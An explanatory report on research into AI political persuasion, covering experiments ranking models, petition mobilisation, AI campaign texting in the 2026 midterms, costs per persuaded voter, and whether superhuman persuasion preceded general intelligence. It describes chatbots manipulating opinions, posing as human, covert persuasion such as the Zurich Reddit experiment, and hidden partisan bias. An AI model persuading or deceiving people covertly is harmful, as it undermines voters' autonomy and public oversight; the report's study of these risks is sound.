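Averaged over both prompts, Claude was the most persuasive model each time. Grok was the least persuasive, except in August, when it roughly tied with GPT-4.1. But the ranking depended on the prompt. GPT-5 was as persuasive with the plain prompt as Claude was at its best, but with the information prompt it was among the least persuasive combinations in the study.

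Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. The raw figures don't show this, since the newer models did no better in November than the older ones had in August. But the two experiments had different designs. Grok 4 was tested in both, so the other models can be compared with it. Grok's effect fell by about 3 pp, which suggests that the November test was harder. Claude's average lead over Grok grew from about 4 to about 7 pp, and OpenAI's model went from level with Grok to almost 4 pp ahead. This suggests that the newer models were somewhat more persuasive, but the margins of error are wide and Grok might instead have been worse at arguing the new positions.

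#### Why more facts hurt GPT

In the levers study, the information prompt was the most persuasive of eight. Here it made no difference on average, because it made some models more persuasive and others less. The evidence is most convincing for the drop in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1's drop was larger than chance would easily explain, and GPT-5 then showed an even larger one. The gains for Claude and Grok were small enough to be chance, though they appeared in both experiments.

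To find out why, the researchers had one OpenAI model read samples of conversations and suggest which habits made some of them more persuasive. Another model then scored all 4,790 conversations from November on ten such habits, from 1 to 5. Urging people to take some action outside the chat, such as calling their state representative, was most closely associated with persuasion. Each extra point for this habit was associated with 0.38 points more attitude change on the five-point scale. For citing sources and numbers, the figure was 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero.

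With the plain prompt, GPT-5 urged people to act far more than any other model did. The information prompt may therefore have replaced an effective tactic, urging action, with an ineffective one. But the urging could also be a result of persuasion rather than a cause, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because a chatbot might suggest calling a representative only once the other person has started to agree. The Nature study also found that explicit calls to vote were among the less persuasive strategies. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign models at random to urge action or not.

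They also object to the Nature experiment in which chatbots could not use facts. Forbidding a model to mention evidence may make it worse at conversation in general, so the loss of persuasiveness doesn't prove that the facts had made the chatbots persuasive. The disagreement affects other results too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave GPT-5.6 Terra the information prompt, and if OpenAI's models persuade better without it, their experiment understated how persuasive that model can be.

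### Changing minds and getting people to act

The outcomes described so far are all answers to survey questions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, in which a chatbot tried to get participants to sign a real petition, for example to introduce proportional representation, protect trees or end the suffering of mother pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and submit the form. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

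The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also received a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot gave 4.9 percentage points more of it to the organisation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with earlier petition experiments and found that the chatbots did about as well as face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and in many cases better. The comparison is rough because the earlier studies vary a lot.

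The methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts, but signatures rose by about the same amount with either (12 and 13 pp). In the second experiment, the team compared eight strategies:

- The information prompt was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 pp.
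- Leading people through a series of increasingly specific commitments, from a shared value to a pledge, added 20.6 pp.
- Helping people plan exactly when, where and how they would act added 21.2 pp.
- Letting the model choose freely among all the strategies added 23.7 pp.

Across versions of the chatbot, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. These correlations are weak evidence by themselves. The first experiment had only 15 versions and the second only eight, so the true values could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The eight strategies in the second experiment also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship hard to see. Stronger evidence is that information affected attitudes and signing so differently in both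 experiments. People's sense of having learned something also predicted attitude change very well (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but did not predict signing.

The correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individuals, so they don't mean that people sign petitions they disagree with. They show that a developer who picks the version that changes the most minds may not get the one that produces the most action. Most research on AI persuasion ranks models and prompts by their effect on attitudes, which limits its use as evidence about behaviour. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI a different kind of prompt in the donation test against professional canvassers from the one it used for politics.

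This is probably because the two outcomes involve different people. Attitudes moved mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already had. Someone who has long thought that farmed pigs suffer has little to learn from a chatbot, but may never have acted on that belief until the chatbot asks. Political scientists call getting such people to act mobilisation, as opposed to persuasion in the narrow sense of winning over the unconvinced.

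Ratings of candidates can easily miss a chatbot's effect on turnout. In the Nature study, chatbots raised their candidate's ratings much more among opponents than among existing supporters. But a supporter who already rates Harris at 95 can hardly go higher, and her rating wouldn't show whether the conversation had made her more likely to vote. If voting works like signing petitions, a chatbot might gain a party more votes by getting its supporters to turn out than by converting its opponents.

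This result may not apply to voting, which takes more effort and comes later. Participants could sign within minutes of the conversation, on the device they were already using, and the researchers describe all the actions they measured as relatively undemanding. A voter has to remember to vote weeks later, find the time, and in many places travel to a polling station.

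## Whether experimental effects carry over to real politics

Nearly everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part in a study, usually for money. A real campaign has to find voters who will talk to its chatbot, and any effect has to last until election day. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part for this reason. He expects the difficulty of getting people's attention to limit good uses of persuasive AI too, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories or helping them quit smoking.

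### Reach, effect and persistence

A campaign's average effect on an electorate is the product of three numbers:

average shift = share of voters reached × immediate effect on each × share of the effect that lasts

The experiments mainly show that AI can raise the second number. In an invented election with a million voters, suppose that 2% have a full conversation with a campaign's chatbot. Suppose also that each conversation leaves a lasting shift of 1.9 pp, which is what remained of AI's effect on policy attitudes five to ten months after the contests with experts. The average shift across the electorate is

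0.02 × 1.9 = 0.038 pp

An advertisement that reaches half the voters and leaves a lasting shift of only 0.1 pp does more:

0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 pp

The chatbot has 19 times the effect on each person, but the advertisement reaches 25 times as many people, so the advertisement has the larger total effect. But the chatbot would overtake it if 2.7% of voters had the conversation instead of 2%, or if the conversation were 50% more persuasive. The sceptical argument therefore requires real figures, especially for how many people will talk to a campaign's chatbot.

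### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to supply those figures. They start from the political scientist John Zaller's idea that a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers deliver the message themselves. Chen and colleagues measured acceptance in two experiments and estimated what it would cost to get people to receive the message. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the paper has since appeared in the Journal of Experimental Political Science.

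In the first experiment, in December 2024, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported letting illegal immigrants pay resident tuition. The researchers picked this video because it had been very persuasive in earlier research. Other participants discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a 0–100 scale, the chatbot moved people by 9.1 points and the teacher by 8.7. Five weeks later, the effects were 5.2 and 4.9 points. Both differences could easily be due to chance, so the experiment didn't show that the chatbot was more persuasive than the teacher or that its effect lasted longer.

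The second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three policies. The advertisements and the chatbot raised the share of supporters by almost exactly the same amount. On the full five-point answer scale, the advertisements did slightly better, by the equivalent of 1.5 points out of 100.

This parity had ended by August 2025, when Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the next generation of models and the chatbots clearly beat the immigration advertisement. But they had also changed the instructions. The earlier prompts drew on training materials for canvassers and told the chatbot to listen, show compassion and build rapport by being vulnerable. A typical chatbot in the second 2025 experiment wrote 281 words, compared with 614 for its successors. In the levers study, a prompt based on deep canvassing did worse than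 one with no method. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from dropping the canvassing style and writing more, rather than from better models.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

To find out what it takes to start a conversation, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74, and 55 people wrote at least one message. With about five cents of computing each, a conversation cost $3.68. In the first experiment, support for the tuition policy was still about 5 percentage points higher a month after the conversation, so the cost per persuaded voter is

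$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74

Offering people $1 to chat brought this down to $53, because more of them accepted. Recruiting through Prolific, the survey website, would cost $48.

For the advertisements, the researchers started from a price of $50 per thousand viewings on YouTube, or five cents each. People in an experiment have to watch, and the researchers had told them to pay careful attention. YouTube viewers may be making tea. The team therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the experimental effect would survive outside the experiment. The median answer was 14%, the lowest 1% and the highest 60%. The researchers used the lowest, which turns a lasting effect of 5 pp into 0.05 pp and gives a cost of

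$0.05 / 0.0005 = $100

They did not discount the chatbot's effect at all, which they acknowledge as a limitation. This choice determines the result, so the table shows both costs under three assumptions about how much of the experimental effect carries over to real politics.

| Share of effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| all of it | $1 | $48–74 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
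| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

The published comparison uses the advertisement's cost from the last row and the chatbot's cost from the first. Within each row, the chatbot costs 48 to 74 times as much as the advertisement. If the median expert is right about advertisements, they cost $7 per persuaded voter, which is less than the chatbot costs even if all of its experimental effect carries over.

The chatbot's effect probably needs a smaller discount, because someone who types replies must be paying some attention. But it still needs one, because the researchers' transcripts suggest that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people recruited through Meta. Better models don't change the conclusion much either. If a chatbot were 50% more persuasive than an advertisement, as in the later immigration test, its cost would fall to about $32–49.

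Simon cites the published figures as evidence that persuasion is now, "at least in theory, dirt cheap". In those figures, talking to one more willing person costs very little, but finding that person accounts for almost all of the $3.68. The figures also count someone as a persuaded voter if she came to support a tuition policy, even if she would still vote for the same candidate.

The number of people a campaign could persuade is also limited. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote two or more messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 voters if the full experimental effect carried over. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million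 people and would persuade 21,000 of them if 1% of the effect carried over, or about 290,000 if 14% did.

### Campaign texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns have found that they can start conversations more cheaply by texting people whose numbers they already have. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns trying this with chatbots before the November midterm elections. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the technology even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns load the chatbots with approved material and use them to record what voters care about, but only some also use them to change voters' minds.

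A person usually writes and sends a campaign's first text message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Nobody seems to know how many campaigns do this. Convos, a company that sells the service, said in July that it had worked with 10 campaigns the year before and was about halfway to its target of more than 100 for 2026.

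Its best-known case is the April election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that Defend Our Courts hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The messages supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, who won easily, and offered a "virtual assistant" to answer questions about her record.

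The table compares how many people took up such invitations. The Wisconsin figures come from Defend Our Courts, and the last row comes from Vector Political, another company that sells AI texting. Nobody independent has checked either set of figures.

| Invitation | Sent to | Response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people | 73 wrote at least twice | 0.9% |
| Wisconsin texts | over 1.1 million people | over 10,000 replied | about 0.9% |
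| Vector Political's texts in 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 conversations | 0.8–1.2% of texts |

The three rates are very similar, although they measure different things. Some people reply to political texts only to ask the sender to stop, so a count of replies can exceed the count of conversations. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* counts the Wisconsin replies as "more than 10,000 conversations", which may be too high. Vector Political might have sent several texts to the same person, in which case its rate per person would be higher. The company also claims that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Multiplying the two gives 0.5–2% of recipients who exchange that many texts, so the 2% in the invented election is at the top of the vendor's own range.

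If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had a proper conversation, and each conversation had the lasting effect of 5 percentage points that Chen and colleagues assumed, the chatbot would have won over about 500 people. That could decide a town council seat, but it could not explain a lopsided statewide result. KSL writes that Convos trained its AI on Taylor's record "to help get her across the finish line". But neither KSL nor Wisconsin Public Radio reports any comparison between voters who got the texts and similar voters who didn't, so her victory is no evidence that the chatbot worked.

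Each conversation may also have a smaller effect by text message than in an experiment. Convos tells campaigns to have the bot write a sentence, introduce itself and ask a question, and its chief executive, Tom Carroll, says the long political text is finished. Short messages are sensible for getting replies, but they give up much of what made AI persuasive in the experiments. AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its speed and message length. A texting bot is still fast (Carroll promises a reply within 30 seconds), but its messages are much shorter. Convos also says the Wisconsin bot used only information from Defend Our Courts, which would leave it fewer facts to draw on than a general chatbot has.

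Campaigns may still benefit from these conversations in ways that attitude ratings don't measure. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told KERA News that his company is "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". He is selling the product, but the claim is plausible, because a campaign would learn from even 20,000 conversations which issues voters ask about most. It could then use that information in advertisements to a wider audience.

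Any advantage may also be temporary. If both sides text voters with equally good chatbots, their effects on the result will partly cancel out, as with advertising. Experts told KERA News that Republicans had been adopting AI faster than Democrats, so the two sides may not have been equal in 2026.

### When voters start the conversation

Reaching people is much easier for a chatbot they already use. ChatGPT, Gemini and four rival services had an estimated 121 million daily users between them in March 2025, according to figures that Chen and colleagues cite. Suppose 30% of voters in the invented election ask one of these chatbots about the candidates, and its answers leave a lasting shift of just 0.2 pp toward one side. The average shift is

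0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 pp

which is more than either the advertisement or the campaign's own chatbot achieved. A small lean in a popular chatbot could therefore matter more than great skill in an unpopular one. Chen and colleagues see the most serious danger here, in someone gaining control of systems that people already rely on for political advice.

Candidates have noticed that voters ask chatbots about them. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, says that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over the answers. His team built a tool for tracking those answers, so he has a reason to believe this. In his main example, a modest one, chatbots did not seem to identify a Denver-area transit board as an elected office, so one candidate created profiles for himself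 and his opponents on Ballotpedia, a website about elections. This helped voters find out that there was a race, which is useful but different from persuading them how to vote.

Mistakes by chatbots could also lead to lost votes, even without persuading anyone. Marketplace mentions a Scottish election in which a chatbot invented a candidate and told a voter the wrong district.

It is less clear whether everyday chatbots persuade people when nobody has told them to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and invented users, starting from questions posted on Reddit about politics, mental health, marketing and general knowledge. They told the models to persuade in some conversations and gave them only minimal instructions in others. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, to check the replies for 40 persuasive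 techniques. At least one technique appeared in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies from models that had not been told to persuade, compared with 63.4% of 372 of the most popular human comments on the same Reddit posts.

These figures are less alarming than they sound. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. The list also includes encouragement, which was especially common when the invented user was struggling with mental health. A chatbot is therefore counted as using a persuasive technique if it tells a depressed student to keep going, or if it gives a reason for its advice, which is what most people want. Because 99.96% of replies count as persuasive, the measure can't be used to tell biased answers from fair ones.

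Poungpeth and colleagues also could not test whether anyone's beliefs changed, because the users were simulated. They found that models give reasons more often than Reddit commenters do, even when nobody has asked to be convinced. Fact-filled argument is what persuades people in the political experiments, so ordinary answers may well move people in whatever direction the answers lean. KSL mentions a study in which chatbots with a deliberate partisan bias shifted voters' opinions, including those of voters who did not share the bias. The chatbots people actually use may not lean far enough to do this, and rival chatbots that lean in different directions would partly offset one another.

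### Labels

One safeguard is to require campaigns to disclose when a message is AI-generated. KSL reports that 29 US states ban political deepfakes (AI-made images, video or voices) or require campaigns to disclose them, but that these laws do not affect how chatbots describe candidates.

Telling people that a message comes from an AI seems to make it little less persuasive. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly varied whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human. The average difference in persuasion was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points on a 0–100 scale, and there was still no clear difference five weeks later. Some participants may not have believed the chatbot when it claimed to be human, which would make the two groups more alike than intended. But other studies have found the same, including one led by Isabel Gallegos that tested labels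 on written messages.

This makes sense if people are responding to the arguments, because a fact about tuition fees is equally relevant whoever wrote it. Learning the chatbot's purpose may matter more. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion, its effect fell by about half. A useful label might therefore include who is paying for the chatbot and what it has been instructed to achieve. The Wisconsin texts partly did this by calling the sender a virtual assistant and making it fairly clear which candidate they supported.

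Labels are useful even if they don't make a chatbot less persuasive, because a voter who knows that a campaign runs the chatbot can decide not to reply or can check its claims elsewhere.

### Would anyone notice?

No report on these campaigns shows that a chatbot changed the result of an election, but polls might not have detected the effect if one had. In the invented election, the campaign's chatbot shifted the average by 0.038 pp, while an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 pp. A poll would need about 6.7 million respondents to detect a shift that small, but the electorate has only one million people.

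A chatbot could convince everyone it talked to without visibly changing an election result. If all 10,000 people who replied to the Wisconsin texts had switched sides, they would have been less than 1% of the recipients. The lack of visible upsets is therefore little evidence of how persuasive AI is in a conversation. It is better evidence that few voters are having persuasive conversations with campaigns, as the response rates also suggest.

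Private conversations are also hard for outsiders to monitor. An opinion piece, Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026), points out that journalists and public outcry often expose misleading campaigns, whereas only the user sees what a chatbot has written. Reporters could describe the AI-generated attack advertisements in this year's Texas Senate race in detail because the campaigns ran them publicly. The Zurich experiment on Reddit came to light only after the researchers told the moderators. If academics could go undetected on a public forum, a more secretive group presumably could too.

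But an operation large enough to sway a national vote is harder to keep secret. It needs accounts, phone numbers and money, and the companies that run the models can search their records for suspicious use. Outsiders can also test a popular chatbot by asking it the same political questions thousands of times, although they may miss answers that depend on a user's earlier conversations. Hidden influence is therefore most plausible when it is small or local, or when it comes from a slight political bias that nobody intended.

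Researchers could learn more from the campaigns that text voters openly. The obvious test is to text a random half of a list and compare the two halves after the election. In the United States, public records show who voted, though not for whom, so the test could at least measure turnout. But it would work badly, because about 99% of the people who get a text don't reply. If 550,000 people received texts and 550,000 did not, the smallest difference in turnout that the comparison could reliably detect is about

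2.8 × 50 × √(2 / 550,000) ≈ 0.27 pp

where 50 is roughly the standard deviation of turnout in percentage points, and 2.8 gives the usual 80% chance of detection. With only 0.9% of the texted half replying, each conversation would have to raise turnout by about 29 pp to produce a difference that large. No experiment suggests that a few text messages can do this.

A better design would wait until people reply, then randomly assign them to either the persuasive chatbot or one that gives only neutral information, such as where to vote. With 5,000 people in each group, the smallest detectable difference is about 2.8 pp per conversation, which is within the range of effects found in experiments. The same people could be surveyed about how they voted. The result would apply only to people who answer political texts, but those are the people a campaign's chatbot can persuade. The test would cost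 a vendor like Convos very little, since the chatbot and the list of voters already exist, and it would give the company better evidence to show its clients than a count of replies.

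## Whether persuasion came first

Whether Altman's forecast was right depends on what else AI could do when it first became more persuasive than people, not on whether chatbots have changed an election. Checking whether persuasion came "well before" general intelligence requires a date for each.

### The two sequences

The dates for persuasion come from experiments. In results first published in 2024, GPT-4 without personal data did about as well as laypeople. A year later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat laypeople who earned money for succeeding. AI then beat elite debaters in contests that Hackenburg and colleagues began on 16 October 2025. It also beat professional canvassers in the team's last experiment, which ended on 13 May 2026.

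Three measures are useful for other abilities. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The tasks are mostly software work, so the horizon measures both coding and the ability to work alone. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so players must explore to find the goal. People can solve all of them.

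The best mathematics score was about 5% in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI introduced on 3 September 2026. Epoch corrected many of the test questions in between, so the two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. The time horizons in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and its later chart. METR has since corrected recent values downward by up to a fifth.

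| Period | Persuasion | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | GPT-4 roughly ties with laypeople | GPT-4's time horizon is 3.5 minutes |
| First half of 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats paid laypeople | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is one hour |
| Second half of 2025 | AI beats elite debaters in text | FrontierMath Tier 4: about 5%; GPT-5's horizon is about 3.5 hours |
| First half of 2026 | AI beats professional canvassers in text | Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours; ARC-AGI-3: 0.5% |
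| September 2026 | no new contest with experts | FrontierMath Tier 4: 97.6%; ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is the most informative model here because it appears in both sequences. In spring 2026 it raised about three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. When ARC-AGI-3 came out that March, it scored 0.5%, the best of any leading model. General intelligence presumably includes working out an unfamiliar game about as well as an ordinary person can. Opus 4.6 could persuade people in text better than experts could while it was still very bad at such games, which is the order Altman predicted.

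The two numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the software that connects a model to the puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with a version that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Some of Opus 4.6's failure may therefore also have come from the setup. The gap also closed quickly. AGI Society reports that within six months of the 0.5% score, Astra was using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

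### An experiment's date is not the ability's date

ARC Prize published Astra's score on the day the model launched. Nobody tests persuasion that fast, since it takes months to recruit champion debaters and thousands of people for them to talk to. Comparing test dates therefore makes superhuman persuasion seem to have arrived later than it did.

One of the six AI persuaders in the contests with experts was ChatGPT-4o. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, 17 months before the contests began. If ChatGPT-4o beat the debaters, AI may have been able to out-persuade experts long before anyone tested whether it could.

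Hackenburg and colleagues plot a separate estimate for each model but give no figure for ChatGPT-4o in the text of their paper. A rough bound is possible. Three of the six models came out only in 2026, so the first experiment presumably used the other three: ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together they beat the debaters by 6.0 pp. Suppose each held a third of the AI conversations and ChatGPT-4o only tied with the debaters. The other two would then need an average lead of 9 pp, because

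(0 + 9 + 9) / 3 = 6

Differences that large between leading models would be surprising. In the levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most and least persuasive of the four company models in the final experiment were only about 3 percentage points apart. ChatGPT-4o therefore probably beat the debaters too, though it is unclear by how much.

Whether the ability dates back to May 2024 is less clear. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o, and the paper doesn't say which version the debaters faced. In the levers study, the March 2025 version was 3.5 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a difference of more than half the AI's average lead over the debaters. If the debaters faced the later version, the result shows only that the ability existed by spring 2025, and the earlier version might have won narrowly or not at all. The models were also given an information prompt, which the same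 researchers had identified as the most effective only through their own experiments, so the models may have had the ability for some time before anyone knew how to bring it out.

There is one weak hint that AI reached expert level at persuasion in 2024. Belluzzo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, was competitive against experienced debaters, though winning a debate is not the same as persuading people.

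### Does persuasion need general ability?

If a model could become more persuasive only by becoming more capable at everything, persuasion could not come much before general intelligence. Comparing individual models suggests that persuasiveness and general capability are partly separate. In the levers study, GPT-4.5 shifted people's views by 10.5 percentage points, less than the March 2025 GPT-4o did, although it took perhaps five times as much computation to train as GPT-4o. A model small enough to run on a laptop was also as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, though only when a larger model chose its replies.

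These results don't show that a weak model can beat experts, because the levers study included no human persuaders. Opus 4.6 is evidence against persuasion coming first, since it was both one of the most capable models of its time and the best persuader in the contests. A model probably needs a good deal of knowledge and fluency before it can out-argue a debater, but not every other ability that general intelligence includes.

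### Mathematics and coding arrived at about the same time

In roughly the same period as the contests with experts, AI went from solving one in 20 of the hardest FrontierMath problems to solving nearly all of them. Few if any mathematicians could score 97.6%, because the problems come from many specialisms, so AI probably passed the typical expert some time before September 2026. It may therefore have passed experts in persuasion a year earlier than in mathematics, a few months earlier, or no earlier.

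It is harder to say when AI reached expert level at coding, because there is no agreed length of task that an AI must be able to complete to qualify. When the contests began, GPT-5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person three and a half hours. Persuasion came first if expert level means finishing projects that take weeks, as professional programmers are expected to do, but coding may have come first if solving short, well-defined problems is enough.

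None of this contradicts Altman, who compared persuasion with general intelligence, not mathematics, but it does bear on his claim that persuasion would come "well before". If AI passes human experts at one skill after another within a couple of years, persuasion can come early and still precede the last skill by only a short time.

Another problem is that the comparison sets a narrow kind of persuasion against a broad kind of mathematics. Pocket calculators beat everyone at arithmetic decades before computers could do research, but nobody called them superhuman mathematicians. The expert contests tested only short typed conversations between strangers. If such conversations make up most of persuasion, AI has passed experts at persuasion. If they are only one part of it, as arithmetic is of mathematics, and the rest includes leadership, negotiation and persuasion in person, then AI has passed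 experts at that part but not yet at the whole skill.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

Some of the people building AI say that general intelligence has arrived. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X after Astra's release, according to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. He added that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems, so he was also promoting his own company's product. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI: "For me personally, I do think we're there." R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in the year he had put progress toward AGI at "70 to 80%".

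Neither man gave a definition or a test in September, as AGI Society points out. Some months earlier, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, which is far short of being superhuman across all cognitive tasks. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

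ARC Prize, whose test produced some of Astra's most impressive scores, warns against reading them as proof of AGI. It designed the puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, which is one part of general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. The two would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Australian specialists are also divided.

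Astra's other results are mixed. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without human scores for comparison, these results can't show whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is outperforming people at most economically valuable work. But a system that was superhuman at virtually everything would probably fail less often.

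AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI attributes its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, to an unreleased model more capable than Astra. The warning also applies to the dated table above, where one model raised the donations and another did the mathematics. A general intelligence would have to do both. Astra came out after the contests with experts had ended.

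Brockman's claim makes Altman's forecast look weaker, because the earlier general intelligence arrived, the less time superhuman persuasion had to come before it. But the forecast looks stronger if Marcus is right that language models are "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the Eliza effect, people's tendency to credit a program with human abilities because it talks like a person. In that case, AI has become better than experts at changing minds while remaining far from general intelligence, as Altman expected.

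### What can be decided now

The disagreement about AGI is largely about what the term means. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Whether persuasion came first therefore needs a separate answer for each definition. The table has one column for the case where Brockman is right about Astra and another for the case where general intelligence is still to come.

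| What counts as superhuman persuasion | General intelligence arrived in September 2026 | General intelligence has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Beating laypeople | persuasion first, by more than a year | persuasion first |
| Beating experts in text | persuasion first, by roughly one to two years | persuasion first, by a margin that is still growing |
| Beating experts in any medium | unknown, because nobody has tested it | undecided |
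| Moving almost anyone to almost anything | probably general intelligence first | undecided |

The estimate of one to two years depends on when the ability to beat experts appeared. The gap is 11 months counting from the first contest with debaters, 18 months from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and 28 months from the original GPT-4o, though the last figure rests on the least certain assumption. Readers may disagree about whether any of these gaps counts as "well before". A year is short for most technologies, but METR's time horizons grew from about an hour to at least 16 hours in little more than a year.

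Even the first column sets a stricter test for Altman's prediction than his wording requires. He wrote "superhuman at general intelligence", and neither Huang nor Brockman claims that. AGI in Brockman's sense can be "jagged", his word for systems that are excellent at some tasks and poor at others. If Altman meant something like Bostrom's superintelligence, the second column applies. In that case, persuasion by text has already come first, and only the length of its lead is unknown.

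The last two rows matter more to readers who think that beating debaters in a chat window is not enough to count as "superhuman". For them, it is still an open question whether persuasion or general intelligence will come first, and Altman could be wrong. Persuading people face to face may require a convincing voice and body as well as long-term planning, and AI might get these only after it has mastered most desk work. Persuading almost anyone of almost anything may be impossible, in which case general intelligence would come first however long it took.

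Researchers could still narrow down when AI first out-persuaded experts by testing Llama 3.1 405B, which is public and so remains available, unlike old models that companies have withdrawn. They could give it the information prompt and have it compete against debaters under the rules of the 2025 contests. If it won, that would show that AI had reached expert-level persuasion by text by July 2024, when AI systems still had time horizons of minutes. If it lost, the ability probably appeared during the following year, much closer to the rapid gains in mathematics and coding.
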